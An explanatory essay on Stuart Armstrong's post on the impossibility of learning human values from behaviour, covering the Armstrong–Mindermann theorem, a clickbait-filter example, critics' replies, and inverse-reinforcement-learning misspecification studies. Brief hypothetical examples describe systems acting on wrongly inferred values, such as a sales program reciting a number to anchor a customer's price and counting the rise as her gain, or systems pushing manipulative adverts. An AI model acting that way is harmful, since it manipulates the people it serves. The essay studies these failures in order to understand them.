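# Stuart Armstrong's "Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning" (2019)

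## What the post argues

Value learning is the attempt to get a machine to work out what people want from data about them, instead of having someone write it all down. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, published the short essay *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* on 2 August 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. He starts from a theorem he had proved with Sören Mindermann, which says that a person's behaviour alone does not determine what she wants, even if we pick the simplest explanation of that behaviour. Armstrong grants that this looks highly theoretical, since most people can tell what others want most of the time. But he argues that it still matters to programmers, who already fill the gap with their own assumptions, often without noticing.

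### The terms and the theorem

The standard technical form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns numbers to actions or outcomes according to how much an agent wants them, and the machine learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes an agent's behaviour and infers the reward function that the agent is pursuing. Ideally, the machine would have the agent's policy, a full description of what the agent does in every situation.

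If people always did what best served their goals, an observer could more or less infer those goals from their behaviour. But people forget, plan badly and hold false beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) therefore distinguish an agent's reward function from its planner, the part that turns the reward function into behaviour, with all the agent's skill and bias. Any way of splitting a policy into a planner p and a reward function R is a planner-reward pair, (p, R), and the observer has to infer both at once. Most researchers had avoided this by fixing the planner in advance. A common choice was noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones and that their errors are random. Many human errors are not random, though. When the Future of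 Humanity Institute announced the paper, it attributed the difficulty of value learning to systematic mistakes, in which people take actions that do not lead to the outcomes they prefer.

An appendix to the paper gives an example of one action that fits two exactly opposite reward functions. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only four tens would beat her. The odds are against Bob holding them, but he has been playing this hand very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win, based on the odds. Or she may want Bob's affection, hope to flatter him by letting him win big, and expect to lose, based on his confidence. Each reward function, combined with the matching way of guessing Bob's cards, produces the same call. Armstrong and Mindermann concede in a footnote that in practice an onlooker could distinguish these motives by watching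 Alice on other occasions, such as when she knew what Bob held. They add that anyone who analyses other people's behaviour is already making a huge number of assumptions.

The theorem generalises the problem, since any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner. Preferring the simplest hypothesis, as scientists ordinarily do when several fit the data equally well, does not work here because the simplest accounts of human behaviour include three that nobody would accept: that people are always fully rational (so whatever someone did is exactly what she wanted), that they are always fully anti-rational, and that they have no preferences. To rule these out, a value-learning system needs a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want or what counts as an error, which observation alone cannot supply. Examples include noisy rationality and the belief that people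 who play poker generally want to win.

### The clickbait filter

Armstrong's example is a company such as Facebook that decides to cut down on clickbait in its feed. The programmers pick out some clickbait posts and check how people engage with them. They train a neural network on these examples to recognise the same kind of engagement on other posts, and it returns many candidates. The programmers label those that clearly are clickbait and those that clearly aren't, add both to the data, and retrain. After a few rounds, they run the network on every post and audit the results occasionally. They also use interpretability tools, which show what features a network responds to, and remove the features that look like mistakes. Armstrong compares this with repairing image networks that looked for human arms when they were supposed to identify dumbbells.

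Armstrong thinks this could well work, but he is interested in how often the programmers have to use their own judgment. They choose the initial examples, which are posts that strike them as clickbait. They decide which candidates are clear cases and which are too murky to label. They also decide how many rounds of retraining to do and how long each should run, settings that look purely technical but affect what the network classifies as clickbait. To audit the network, a programmer looks at a post and agrees or disagrees with its classification. Even the interpretability step, which sounds the most objective, needs someone to decide which features belong. That is easy with dumbbells, since an arm is not part of a dumbbell. But if the network responds to headlines that hold back a key fact, whether to keep that feature depends on whether readers enjoy the suspense or resent it, which the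 programmers can't learn by inspecting the network.

Programmers who build a dog detector make all the same choices, and nobody worries about it. Armstrong says the difference is that "dog" has a somewhat objective definition, apart from odd cases, and the programmers' choices approximate it, while clickbait has no such definition. He defines clickbait roughly as something that a person is likely to click on but "wouldn't really ultimately want to see". A company can log clicks, which are behaviour, but what a person really wants to see is a preference, and by the theorem no amount of logged behaviour yields a preference without an added assumption. Surveying readers doesn't solve this, because their answers are also behaviour. Someone still has to assume that the considered answer, rather than the click, shows what the reader wants, which is probably a good assumption but not one that comes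 from the data.

### Why people agree anyway

The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Yet people regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes. They often agree in these judgments, and the person being judged often agrees too. Armstrong argues that this is because they all make assumptions, and evolution, which he calls "so very lazy", gave everyone nearly the same ones. He writes that humans are "essentially all the same" compared with a random agent that uses random assumptions to interpret another random agent.

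A few days later, on 6 August, Armstrong (2019) explained this further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He suggests that people have a kind of evolved empathy machine, which models another person as a human like oneself. It predicts others fairly well because people's goals evolved together with their expectations of how someone with those goals will behave. Everyone uses it by instinct, so its conclusions feel like facts about the other person, though they are interpretations. He compares this to the idea that Thor is angry, which people find easy to think even though a full description of an angry god would be much more complex than the theory of electromagnetism. Such ideas remain complex for a machine that lacks the human equipment.

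Armstrong concludes from the shared assumptions that it is, to a large extent, "perfectly valid" for programmers to use their own when they define clickbait or assess what other people value. A programmer judging whether a headline is a cheat relies on assumptions very like the reader's. He says this may be the only way to do it until someone solves the general problem, and is certainly the only easy way. One commenter compared the procedure to a jury, which asks humans directly because written law only approximates human opinion.

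The post is thus much less pessimistic than its title. Armstrong only sketches his evolutionary explanation and cites no studies for it, but the paper contains a separate argument for the same conclusion. In the version for the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that people must share some prior assumptions, because their judgements of each other often agree and neither observation nor simplicity can produce that agreement. This argument is hard to reject if the theorem is right, but it doesn't establish how extensive the shared assumptions are.

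### Two lessons for programmers

Armstrong mainly asks programmers to notice when they are building normative assumptions into a system. An engineer who removes an obvious failure thinks of it as debugging, but if the system has to judge what people want, she may be writing in her own view of what they want. In the paper, he and Mindermann had argued that value-learning methods will need to build in normative assumptions, no matter how powerful the methods become. In the essay he goes further and argues that programmers already build them in, in quite ordinary projects, but call it something else.

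The concept "dog" is fuzzy at the edges, but Armstrong expects "human preferences" to be much fuzzier, because people's assumptions about preferences are a series of evolutionary kludges and do not track any single natural thing. He therefore predicts that a system will behave badly when programmers extrapolate from their assumptions, or when it runs into distribution shift, a change between the cases its makers built it on and the cases it later meets. The programmers will then have to patch it with further assumptions. Distribution shift can also make a dog detector trained only on daylight photos fail at night, but its makers know what they want it to detect and can photograph dogs in the dark. If a company builds its clickbait filter for headlines and the feed then fills up with short videos, the programmers have no comparable definition to return to. They must make new decisions about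 which videos people would rather not have watched, and their old rulings on headlines may be little help.

The other lesson is that programmers should look out for cases where users may not share their assumption. A programmer who regards celebrity gossip as a waste of time will treat every click on it as a lapse, even if the reader considers it a pleasant way to spend ten minutes. Armstrong thinks programmers will notice such differences more easily if they know they are making assumptions. A programmer who believes she is approximating an objective category will tend to attribute the reader's disagreement to error.

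Armstrong gives no real cases of such a divergence in the essay, but his paper with Mindermann cites some relevant evidence. In a 1984 study, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in survey research, changing the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. These findings are in slight tension with "essentially all the same". The two are compatible, since differences between people that are tiny compared with their differences from a random agent may still be large for a company with users on several continents. But the findings suggest that divergence between programmers and users is a more routine hazard than the essay's relaxed tone implies.

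### How much programmers must assume

In the comments under the essay, a reader questioned whether the theorem has much force. It is one of the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method of learning or searching beats the others unless one assumes something about the problem. The commenter pointed out that such theorems do not prove that intelligence is impossible, and that one can deduce something non-trivial about what people want if one assumes that human values are simple, meaning they have a short description, and that human behaviour is quite good at fulfilling them.

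Armstrong replied, "And you will deduce them wrong." Assuming that values are simple favours the conclusion that people have no preferences, since that is the simplest possibility. Assuming that people are quite good at getting what they want also goes wrong if it means that they are noisily rational. He might agree with the assumption if it means a proper account of human limits that distinguishes biases from preferences, but whoever assumes that has already done all the hard work.

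Armstrong had worked through the trouble with noisy rationality in an earlier post, *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise*. It builds on a classic experiment on anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number has on people's estimates. The experimenters asked American students whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked what they would pay; the digits strongly distorted the answers. Armstrong imagines a person who values a cordless keyboard at $25, with a random error whose standard deviation is $5. Once she has thought about her digits, s, her price becomes

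¾ × $25 + ¼ × s, plus the random error.

The digits average about 50 over many trials, so the price averages $31.25. An observer who starts by assuming that she values the keyboard at $25 and makes random errors will find it harder to attribute the extra $6.25 to chance as the data accumulate. That leaves two theories, which fit equally well and are about equally complex. Either the keyboard is worth $25 to her and she has an anchoring bias, or she has no bias and wants the keyboard more after hearing a large number. Noisy rationality doesn't allow for a systematic bias, so an observer who assumes it must choose the second theory.

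The error can do harm when a machine acts on it. A sales program that made it could recite the number 99 to the customer, calculate that the keyboard was now worth $43.50 to her, and count the increase as a benefit to her. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar worry about systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the purchases that people really like the products.

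The commenter answered that the aim had only ever been to get from null or meaningless values to "just wrong" ones, not to correct ones. An AI with such values, the commenter said, might fill the world with drugged brains in vats. Nobody wants that, but it is closer to human values than a world full of paperclips, the field's stock example of a goal unrelated to anything human. From there, people or an AI could refine the model of human rationality. Armstrong disagreed again. He said that capping the complexity of human rationality and assuming noisy rationality would produce values that the commenter too would call meaningless. He said he was trying to think of ways to test this, and the exchange ended there.

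Armstrong and the commenter disagreed about degree, and neither showed the other to be wrong. The keyboard example supports Armstrong's claim that the deduced values will be mistaken, but it also fits the commenter's point that a person who seems to want a keyboard somewhat too much is still recognisably a person who wants a keyboard. The commenter had conceded at the outset that some normative assumption is needed, because "people are quite good at fulfilling their values" is itself one.

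Armstrong is fairly hopeful about how many assumptions are needed. In February 2020 he posted a brief list of other versions of the no-free-lunch result. One is that any definition which separates biases from preferences must either be complicated or draw on what humans judge to be a bias. Another is that programmers who correct a bug in a value-learning system are often injecting their own preferences. He wrote that all the items are true and that the key question is to what extent. People produce a great deal of data, from which a system could learn their values once it had the basic assumptions right. But they produce most of it for other people, who take the unspoken part for granted, so it contains few explicit labels for a machine to use. He felt that "we probably only need a few assumptions", though maybe more than some optimists believe, and he did not say which ones.

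## Why behaviour does not determine preferences: the proof and the replies to it

The theorem behind Armstrong's essay holds even with unlimited data. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows a person's whole policy and how the world responds to each of her actions, so it can predict everything she does and would learn nothing by watching her longer. They then ask what the observer can conclude about her reward function.

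### Any reward function fits any policy

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, p(R) is the policy that planner p produces from reward function R, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every π and every R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, and they call this trivial. They compare the result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" without an extra assumption.

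Researchers already knew of milder forms of this ambiguity. For example, an observer can't tell from behaviour whether every reward has been doubled, but this is harmless because the best choices stay the same. Other ambiguities disappear once the observer has seen the agent act in enough different environments. But those results concern an agent who always chooses the best option. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces them back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper, which introduced the field. It treats Armstrong and Mindermann's setting separately because the observer there must learn both the reward function and the person's way of choosing from the same data.

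Economists face a similar problem when they try to infer from people's choices what they want, what they believe will happen and how heavily they discount the future. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites proofs going back to 1993 that choices alone are not enough to do this. It also describes a case in which researchers could infer beliefs because they had assumed the preferences. They assumed that a professional tennis player wants to win the game she is serving, put reasonable limits on what she might believe, and inferred from her serves how likely she thinks each strategy is to succeed.

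### One user, four explanations

Consider a user who clicks on every clickbait headline and skips every plain one. At least four explanations fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | Clickbait: click / skip | Plain headline: click / skip | How she chooses | What a feed should do with clickbait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | takes the highest reward | show it |
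| Fully anti-rational | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | takes the lowest reward | hide it |
| No preferences | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | follows a fixed habit | makes no difference |
| Lured | −0.5 / 0 | −0.2 / 0 | clicks on anything that teases her, otherwise takes the highest reward | hide it |

Under the rational explanation, she gets a reward of 1 whatever she does, so skipping a plain headline is as good for her as clicking on clickbait. Most people would find the lured explanation more believable. Under that explanation, she would rather not read either kind of article, but the clickbait overcomes her judgment.

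Now suppose that a feed has 100 clickbait headlines to show or hide, and that hiding one has the same effect as her skipping it. If she is rational, showing them all gives her a reward of 100. If she is lured, it gives her −50. Hiding them all gives her 0 in either case, so the best feed shows every headline if she is rational and none if she is lured. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage from a wrong choice by regret, which is the reward under the best policy minus the reward actually received. If the company mistakes a lured user for a rational one and shows the headlines, the regret is 0 − (−50) = 50. If it mistakes a rational user for a lured one and hides them, the regret is 100 − 0 = 100. The company could not detect either mistake from its click logs, which would look the same whether she was rational or lured.

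Armstrong and Mindermann take a result about how badly this can go from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied machines that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. Rewards in this setting run from −1 to 1, so the worst regret over 100 headlines is 200. A feed that tossed a coin for each headline would have an expected regret of at most 100, and no policy could guarantee less.

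A referee for Armstrong and Mindermann's NeurIPS 2018 submission thought this part had little novelty, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved nearly the same thing. The referee advised emphasising simplicity instead.

### Why simplicity does not help

Results of this kind usually matter much less once we prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their proof shows how to turn any compatible pair into a degenerate one, which fits the behaviour but which nobody would accept.

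Start with the shortest program for any pair that fits the person's behaviour. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy π. A few more instructions will turn π into any of three degenerate pairs:

- an indifferent planner, which follows π regardless of the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else;
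- an anti-greedy planner, which always takes the lowest immediate reward, with the same rewards made negative.

These are the users in the table who have no preferences, are fully rational, or are fully anti-rational. The extra instructions are short. A greedy planner, for instance, needs little more than a loop that compares the available actions. If the extra instructions never take more than c bits, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest possible pair. If the shortest pair were a million bits long and c were 100, all three would be at most 1,000,100 bits long.

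Signs can also be reversed in pairs that are not degenerate. The planner −p does with R whatever p does with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour as (p, R), and its length differs by at most c. In the reversed lured explanation, the user gains 0.5 from every piece of clickbait she opens, so the feed should show her all the clickbait it has. Her mistake is to skip the plain headlines, which would have given her 0.2 each.

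All this depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that one could invent a language in which the right pair takes one character to write and every other pair takes pages. They therefore prove their results for "reasonable" languages, in which c is low enough to satisfy our intuitions, and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. I don't think this gap matters much, since the steps they need are short in any ordinary language.

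They also considered other measures of simplicity. One option is to penalise running time as well as length, since the greedy planner looks slow: it has to run π once for every available action. But this doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as π itself. It doesn't exclude the other two either if planners may read the reward function's code, because a planner could detect that the code merely wraps π and run π directly. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward function alone, fails because every degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex fails too, because someone could use the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

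### The part that remains a conjecture

The proof shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. It doesn't show that the pair people would accept, which gives a sensible account of a person's wants and errors, is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative.

They argue first that the accepted pair has to contain a great deal of detail about human error. For anchoring, it must specify how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as an error, so any pair includes choices that the behaviour does not determine. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles on which many people violate the standard rules of rational choice. Their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and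 some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

The version that the conference referees read made this claim an assumption of a formal theorem. One referee complained that the assumption was strong and unjustified, and that the constant in the theorem had no upper limit, but later found the authors' reply convincing.

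Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, later argued that none of the three arguments establishes the conjecture. A pair can be very complex and still be the simplest way to produce the behaviour, since human behaviour is very complex. Every degenerate pair contains π, which a program has to produce somehow. If the shortest way to do that is to simulate a person with ordinary wants and biases, a search through programs in order of length will reach the accepted pair before any degenerate one. Kokotajlo did not believe that this was so, but he argued that the paper had not ruled it out.

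Armstrong replied that the accepted pair produces the behaviour and also implies that anchoring is a bias and that paying extra for better chocolate isn't. The degenerate pairs contain almost no such information, since on two of them the person never errs, and on the third she errs by the same amount at every step. He compared the pairs to two compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and the other into the same picture plus a second, intricate one, the second file must be larger, unless the second picture is easy to compute from the first. Kokotajlo answered that this begged the question, because if the accepted pair is the shortest route to the behaviour, the information about biases adds no complexity. Armstrong agreed that this was possible, but said that the claim needed support and that the failure so far to find an easy way to get from behaviour to biases counts against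 it.

I think Kokotajlo is right about the logic, but the conjecture remains unproven. It is clearly true in the clickbait example, because "click if it's clickbait" is much shorter than the explanation that the person was lured, but a description of a whole person's behaviour would be far longer than that rule.

Armstrong thought simplicity could not separate the accepted pair from the reversed pair, because the two are similar in length. Kokotajlo objected that similar lengths can still differ. The usual way of converting simplicity into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so if the accepted pair were only ten bits shorter, it would be about a thousand times likelier than its reverse. But a difference that small may result from the choice of programming language, and it would be rash to let that choice determine what a machine infers about people's preferences.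 Machine-learning engineers usually write down a loss to minimise, not a reward to maximise, and in a language built around minimising, the reversed pair could well be the shorter one.

### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo also objected that the argument proves too much. Physicists, too, explain events by a pair, the laws of nature and the initial conditions, and that pair has degenerate versions. In one, the universe begins as an empty void and a law lists everything that happens afterwards. In another, the initial conditions already contain the whole of history and the laws do nothing. He asked why such pairs should stop people who study preferences from relying on simplicity if they don't stop physicists.

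Armstrong's best answer is in another post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. He invents a rival to general relativity in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could favour one theory over the other, but an engineer doesn't need to choose between them, because both give the same predictions. The choice between theories of a person's preferences matters a great deal, because we want a machine to act on those preferences. A commenter on the post gave the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning. One theory holds that he would prefer to drink less but can't manage it. Another holds that he wants heroin, which he would visibly enjoy if he tried it, and that his failure to try it is a mistake. Both can predict his behaviour perfectly, but a machine that used the second to help him would be a disaster.

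Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists want not only to make predictions but also to know what would have happened in other circumstances, and that the division between laws and initial conditions matters for the second aim. This is a fair point, and it weakens the contrast. But he did not expect simplicity to be enough for preferences either. He suspected that even the simplest account of a human brain would have many components, and that people would still argue about which of them a machine should serve and which it should try to improve on.

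### Looking inside the person

Some critics thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had restricted the evidence too much. Under *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, a commenter called Veedrac described a chess program that looks for the move with the highest score. If the scores are reversed and the program looks for the lowest, it becomes "anti-rational" in the paper's terms. But if this second program runs on a machine that stores positive and negative numbers the opposite way round, exactly the same wires light up as in the first. Veedrac concluded that the difference between the two programs exists only in our description of them. For a physical person, however, simplicity might well distinguish someone who competently seeks good experiences from someone who seeks bad ones and always fails, because happiness and misery really differ, whichever sign we give them.

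Armstrong answered in his post on preferences as a stance. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as an agent with beliefs and goals because this helps us predict it. Armstrong's stance is instead meant to find out what a person wants so that someone can satisfy it, and a stance that is good for prediction may be bad for that. He writes that a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that they are fully rational.

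Armstrong and Veedrac never fully resolved their disagreement. Veedrac agreed that preferences are an interpretation but insisted that a simple description differs from a simple physical system, and Armstrong said he was confused about what objection remained. Armstrong concedes part of Veedrac's point in the paper. If we could read the mind of Alice, the poker player, as a program, we might find that she calls when the cards give her a better than even chance of winning, or that she calls when Bob's manner gives her a worse than even chance. Either finding would reveal her motive, provided we knew that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really stood for that, but the variables in a brain have no labels.

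So evidence from inside the head can determine preferences that behaviour can't. Veedrac thought a machine that understood what unhappiness feels like would not have to assume our preferences. But it would still have to assume that people want to avoid what feels bad. Few would dispute that as a general rule, although people who run marathons or watch horror films complicate it.

### What people say about themselves

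Another commenter, writing under Kokotajlo's critique, proposed a more practical source of evidence in what people say about their own errors. People say that if they were more rational they would be exercising instead of watching television, and they would certainly deny that they want nothing. The commenter thought such remarks rule out the degenerate pairs.

Formally, a person's remarks don't determine her preferences either, because remarks, like survey answers, are behaviour. If a user complains that she wastes her evenings on clickbait, the explanation that treats her as fully rational gives her a reward of 1 for complaining, and the one that treats her as indifferent makes complaining another of her habits. Armstrong replied that anyone who uses a remark as evidence must assume it is true and know what in the speaker's head it refers to.

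Armstrong is right that the commenter's proposal needs an assumption, namely that people mostly mean what they say about their own wishes. But that assumption is simple, nearly everyone accepts it, and it lets us use an enormous amount of text as evidence of what people want. The proposal works quite well in practice, even though it doesn't get around the theorem.

Even sincere remarks can leave some preferences unknown. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) describes two possible worlds in which a person leaves the same messages and reports of her feelings but has different wishes about a commitment she has never mentioned. A program that sees only this archive must behave the same way in both worlds. Its chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds therefore add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more. Extra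 messages from the same source don't help if they are equally likely in both worlds. The paper adds that this does not make personal preferences impossible to learn. The gap is narrower than Armstrong and Mindermann's, because someone could ask her and, if she is honest, learn the answer.

### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, made the most ambitious attempt to infer goals from behaviour alone. She asks whether the behaviour is much more complex than the goal meant to explain it. The rule for who has won a game of chess is short, but a program that plays chess well is long or needs a lot of computation. When a short goal explains much more complex behaviour, it is probably more than a redescription of that behaviour.

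In one version of her measure, a policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there is a goal U, and a set of beliefs about the world, such that every policy π′ that achieves U at least as well as π does satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D + g.

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and D is a penalty for beliefs that depart from a neutral starting point. In other words, any program that matches the agent's success must be at least g bits longer than the goal and the beliefs together. Another version also penalises computing time and memory.

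This rules out all three degenerate pairs. A reward for "doing what π does" contains the whole policy, so it is about as long as the behaviour and g is near zero. If the reward is zero everywhere, the simplest rule does as well as the agent. The anti-rational agent gets the lowest possible reward, so any simple rule can match it.

Kosoy presented one of her conjectures as opposing Armstrong's thesis. Roughly, it states that if two different goals both give a policy a high enough score, then the best way to pursue one is also nearly the best way to pursue the other. If so, a machine would not need to know which goal was the real one. She has not proved the conjecture, and she later said that her formal statement was probably false, though another version might work. In the comments on her *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, a reader also asked whether one could alter a goal slightly,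 far from anything the best policy does, without changing which policy is best. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false" and suggested repairs.

Her measure also assumes a competent agent, one that may make mistakes but still does better than any simple program. The lured user fails this test. By the user's own preferences, she loses 0.5 on every piece of clickbait, while the very short rule "skip everything" loses nothing. Applied to the user's clicks alone, the measure would therefore not attribute to her a preference for avoiding clickbait, which is the preference that the company's filter is supposed to serve.

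## Studies that assume or try to learn how people err

A company that wants to serve the lured user has to assume something about how she errs. It can write down a theory of her errors, or try to learn them from data using weaker assumptions. Researchers have tried both, mostly on simulated people, because whoever programs a simulated person knows what that person really wants and can check whether the method inferred it correctly.

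### Learning the errors from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A program that attributes this to the wrong bias may badly misjudge her preferences. If it infers that she overvalues short-term rewards, it may conclude that she enjoys writing through the night and, the researchers joke, delete her draft so that she can write it again.

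They therefore tried to learn the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann considered promising. Their simulated people walked around random 14 × 14 mazes in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One kind of walker was optimal, while the others gave in to small rewards nearby, took long detours to avoid such temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a version that made random errors, for twelve kinds in all. A neural network learned how the walkers turned rewards into moves, and the program then worked backwards from moves to rewards. Its score was the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect plan for the inferred rewards would collect.

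The researchers always assumed that a walker plans the same way in similar mazes. That assumption still allows the anti-rational explanation, so they added one of two others. In one version, they gave the program the true rewards in 7,000 mazes and had it infer the rest. In the other, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then let it adjust to the walkers, which amounts to assuming that people are fairly good at getting what they want.

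| What the program assumed | Six walkers without random errors | Six walkers with random errors | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walkers are optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Walkers are noisily rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Planner learned from mazes with known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Planner learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Planner learned with neither | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
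| Walkers are optimal, with exact planning | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning beat both standard assumptions on average, but the gain came from the walkers who also made random errors. For the other walkers, learning did no better than assuming they were optimal.

Without either extra assumption, the program recovered almost none of the reward but predicted behaviour well. After the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of the optimal walker's moves, against 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. Better prediction did not come with a better account of the walker's reward, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

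Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network as the planner. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation, the score for an optimal walker rose from about 86% to 98.1%. But the exact calculation did badly on most of the walkers that made random errors, as real people do, so they seem to have underrated learning. An exact calculation that allowed for random errors might still have beaten both methods.

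### What a wrong model of people costs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a slightly wrong model of a person leads to only a slightly wrong reward function. They proved that in the worst case, in any task with continuous actions, such as steering, a person can behave almost exactly as the model predicts while the observer infers her reward function with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They constructed this person by giving her odd habits at precisely the actions the observer happened to record, and real people are unlikely to have such habits.

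They then excluded such people by assuming, roughly, that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better will never make her switch to vanilla. Under a precise version of this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the model is the average difference between the predicted and actual probabilities of her actions, on a standard scale called KL divergence. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the ceiling on the error in the reward. The condition is not universal, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

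They also tested ten people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. People did not compensate properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The program's estimates became more accurate as the researchers blended more of the players' real habits into its model, and there was no sign that small mistakes in the model caused large ones in the estimates. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers already knew where the pads were when they recorded the players' habits.

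Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, were less optimistic. Their paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out which errors each standard assumption tolerates. An observer who assumes perfect rationality has no guarantee of finding the best policy if the person departs from rationality at all. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will still find it, provided that the person's most likely choice in every situation is the best one for her. Suppose a reader would rather skip clickbait but gives in 40% of the time. The second observer will correctly conclude that she prefers to skip it. If she gives in 60% of the time, or always, like the lured user, the observer will wrongly conclude that she prefers to click.

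Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of such mistakes in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. On their scale, two reward functions are at distance 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and at distance 1 if they rank them in reverse. They proved that under noisy rationality, or any other model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, an arbitrarily small error about the behaviour can produce a distance close to 1. For example, if one person prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 and another prefers coffee by the same amount, under noisy rationality they choose tea about 50.25% and 49.75% of the time, so an observer could easily confuse them. But either person would lose only 0.01 per cup from the mistake, so a large distance on this scale need not mean a large loss.

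A mistake about patience can be more serious. The discount rate is the number a reward's value is multiplied by for each step it is delayed. Suppose a person's rate is 0.9, the observer assumes 0.91, and a reward function gives her 910 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At the observer's rate, the penalty counts as 0.91 × 1,000 = 910 when she enters, so it cancels the reward and the room makes no difference to her behaviour. The observer therefore can't rule this reward function out. At her real rate, the penalty counts as only 900, so each visit gains 10. A machine that used this reward function with her real rate would keep sending her into a room she doesn't care about. The rewards and penalties can be arbitrarily large, so even a tiny mistake about the discount rate removes any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. Skalse and Abate proved the same for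 mistakes about what her actions lead to. A mistake about how noisy she is doesn't have this effect, because it changes how strong her preferences look but not their order.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a small mistake about the discount rate has a limited effect. The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assumed that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments only one number in it was unknown, such as the position of the pad, which leaves no room for payments that cancel. Skalse and Abate allowed every reward function. They criticise the assumption of a unique best fit as false in most real cases, but accept that a narrower set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as it includes the true one. So small errors in the model of a person are fairly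 safe if the programmers already know roughly what kind of thing she wants, but dangerous otherwise.

Route planning is one of the safer cases, because nobody had to work out whether travellers wanted to reach their destinations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that Google Maps inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million trips, weighing factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and improved route quality by 16–24%.

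Another option is to assume less about the errors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set only an upper limit on how much reward each person loses through errors, without modelling the errors themselves. They keep every reward function under which nobody exceeds her limit. Adding people can only narrow this set. They proved that it can shrink towards the reward functions that fit an ideal person, even if nobody in the data is close to ideal, provided that people's behaviour is varied enough. But someone has to choose the limits, and setting one too low may exclude the true reward function. The set also always includes the reward function under which people have no preferences, since nobody can lose anything under it, and Kim and colleagues need further steps to remove it.

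### Inferring the errors when the wants are known

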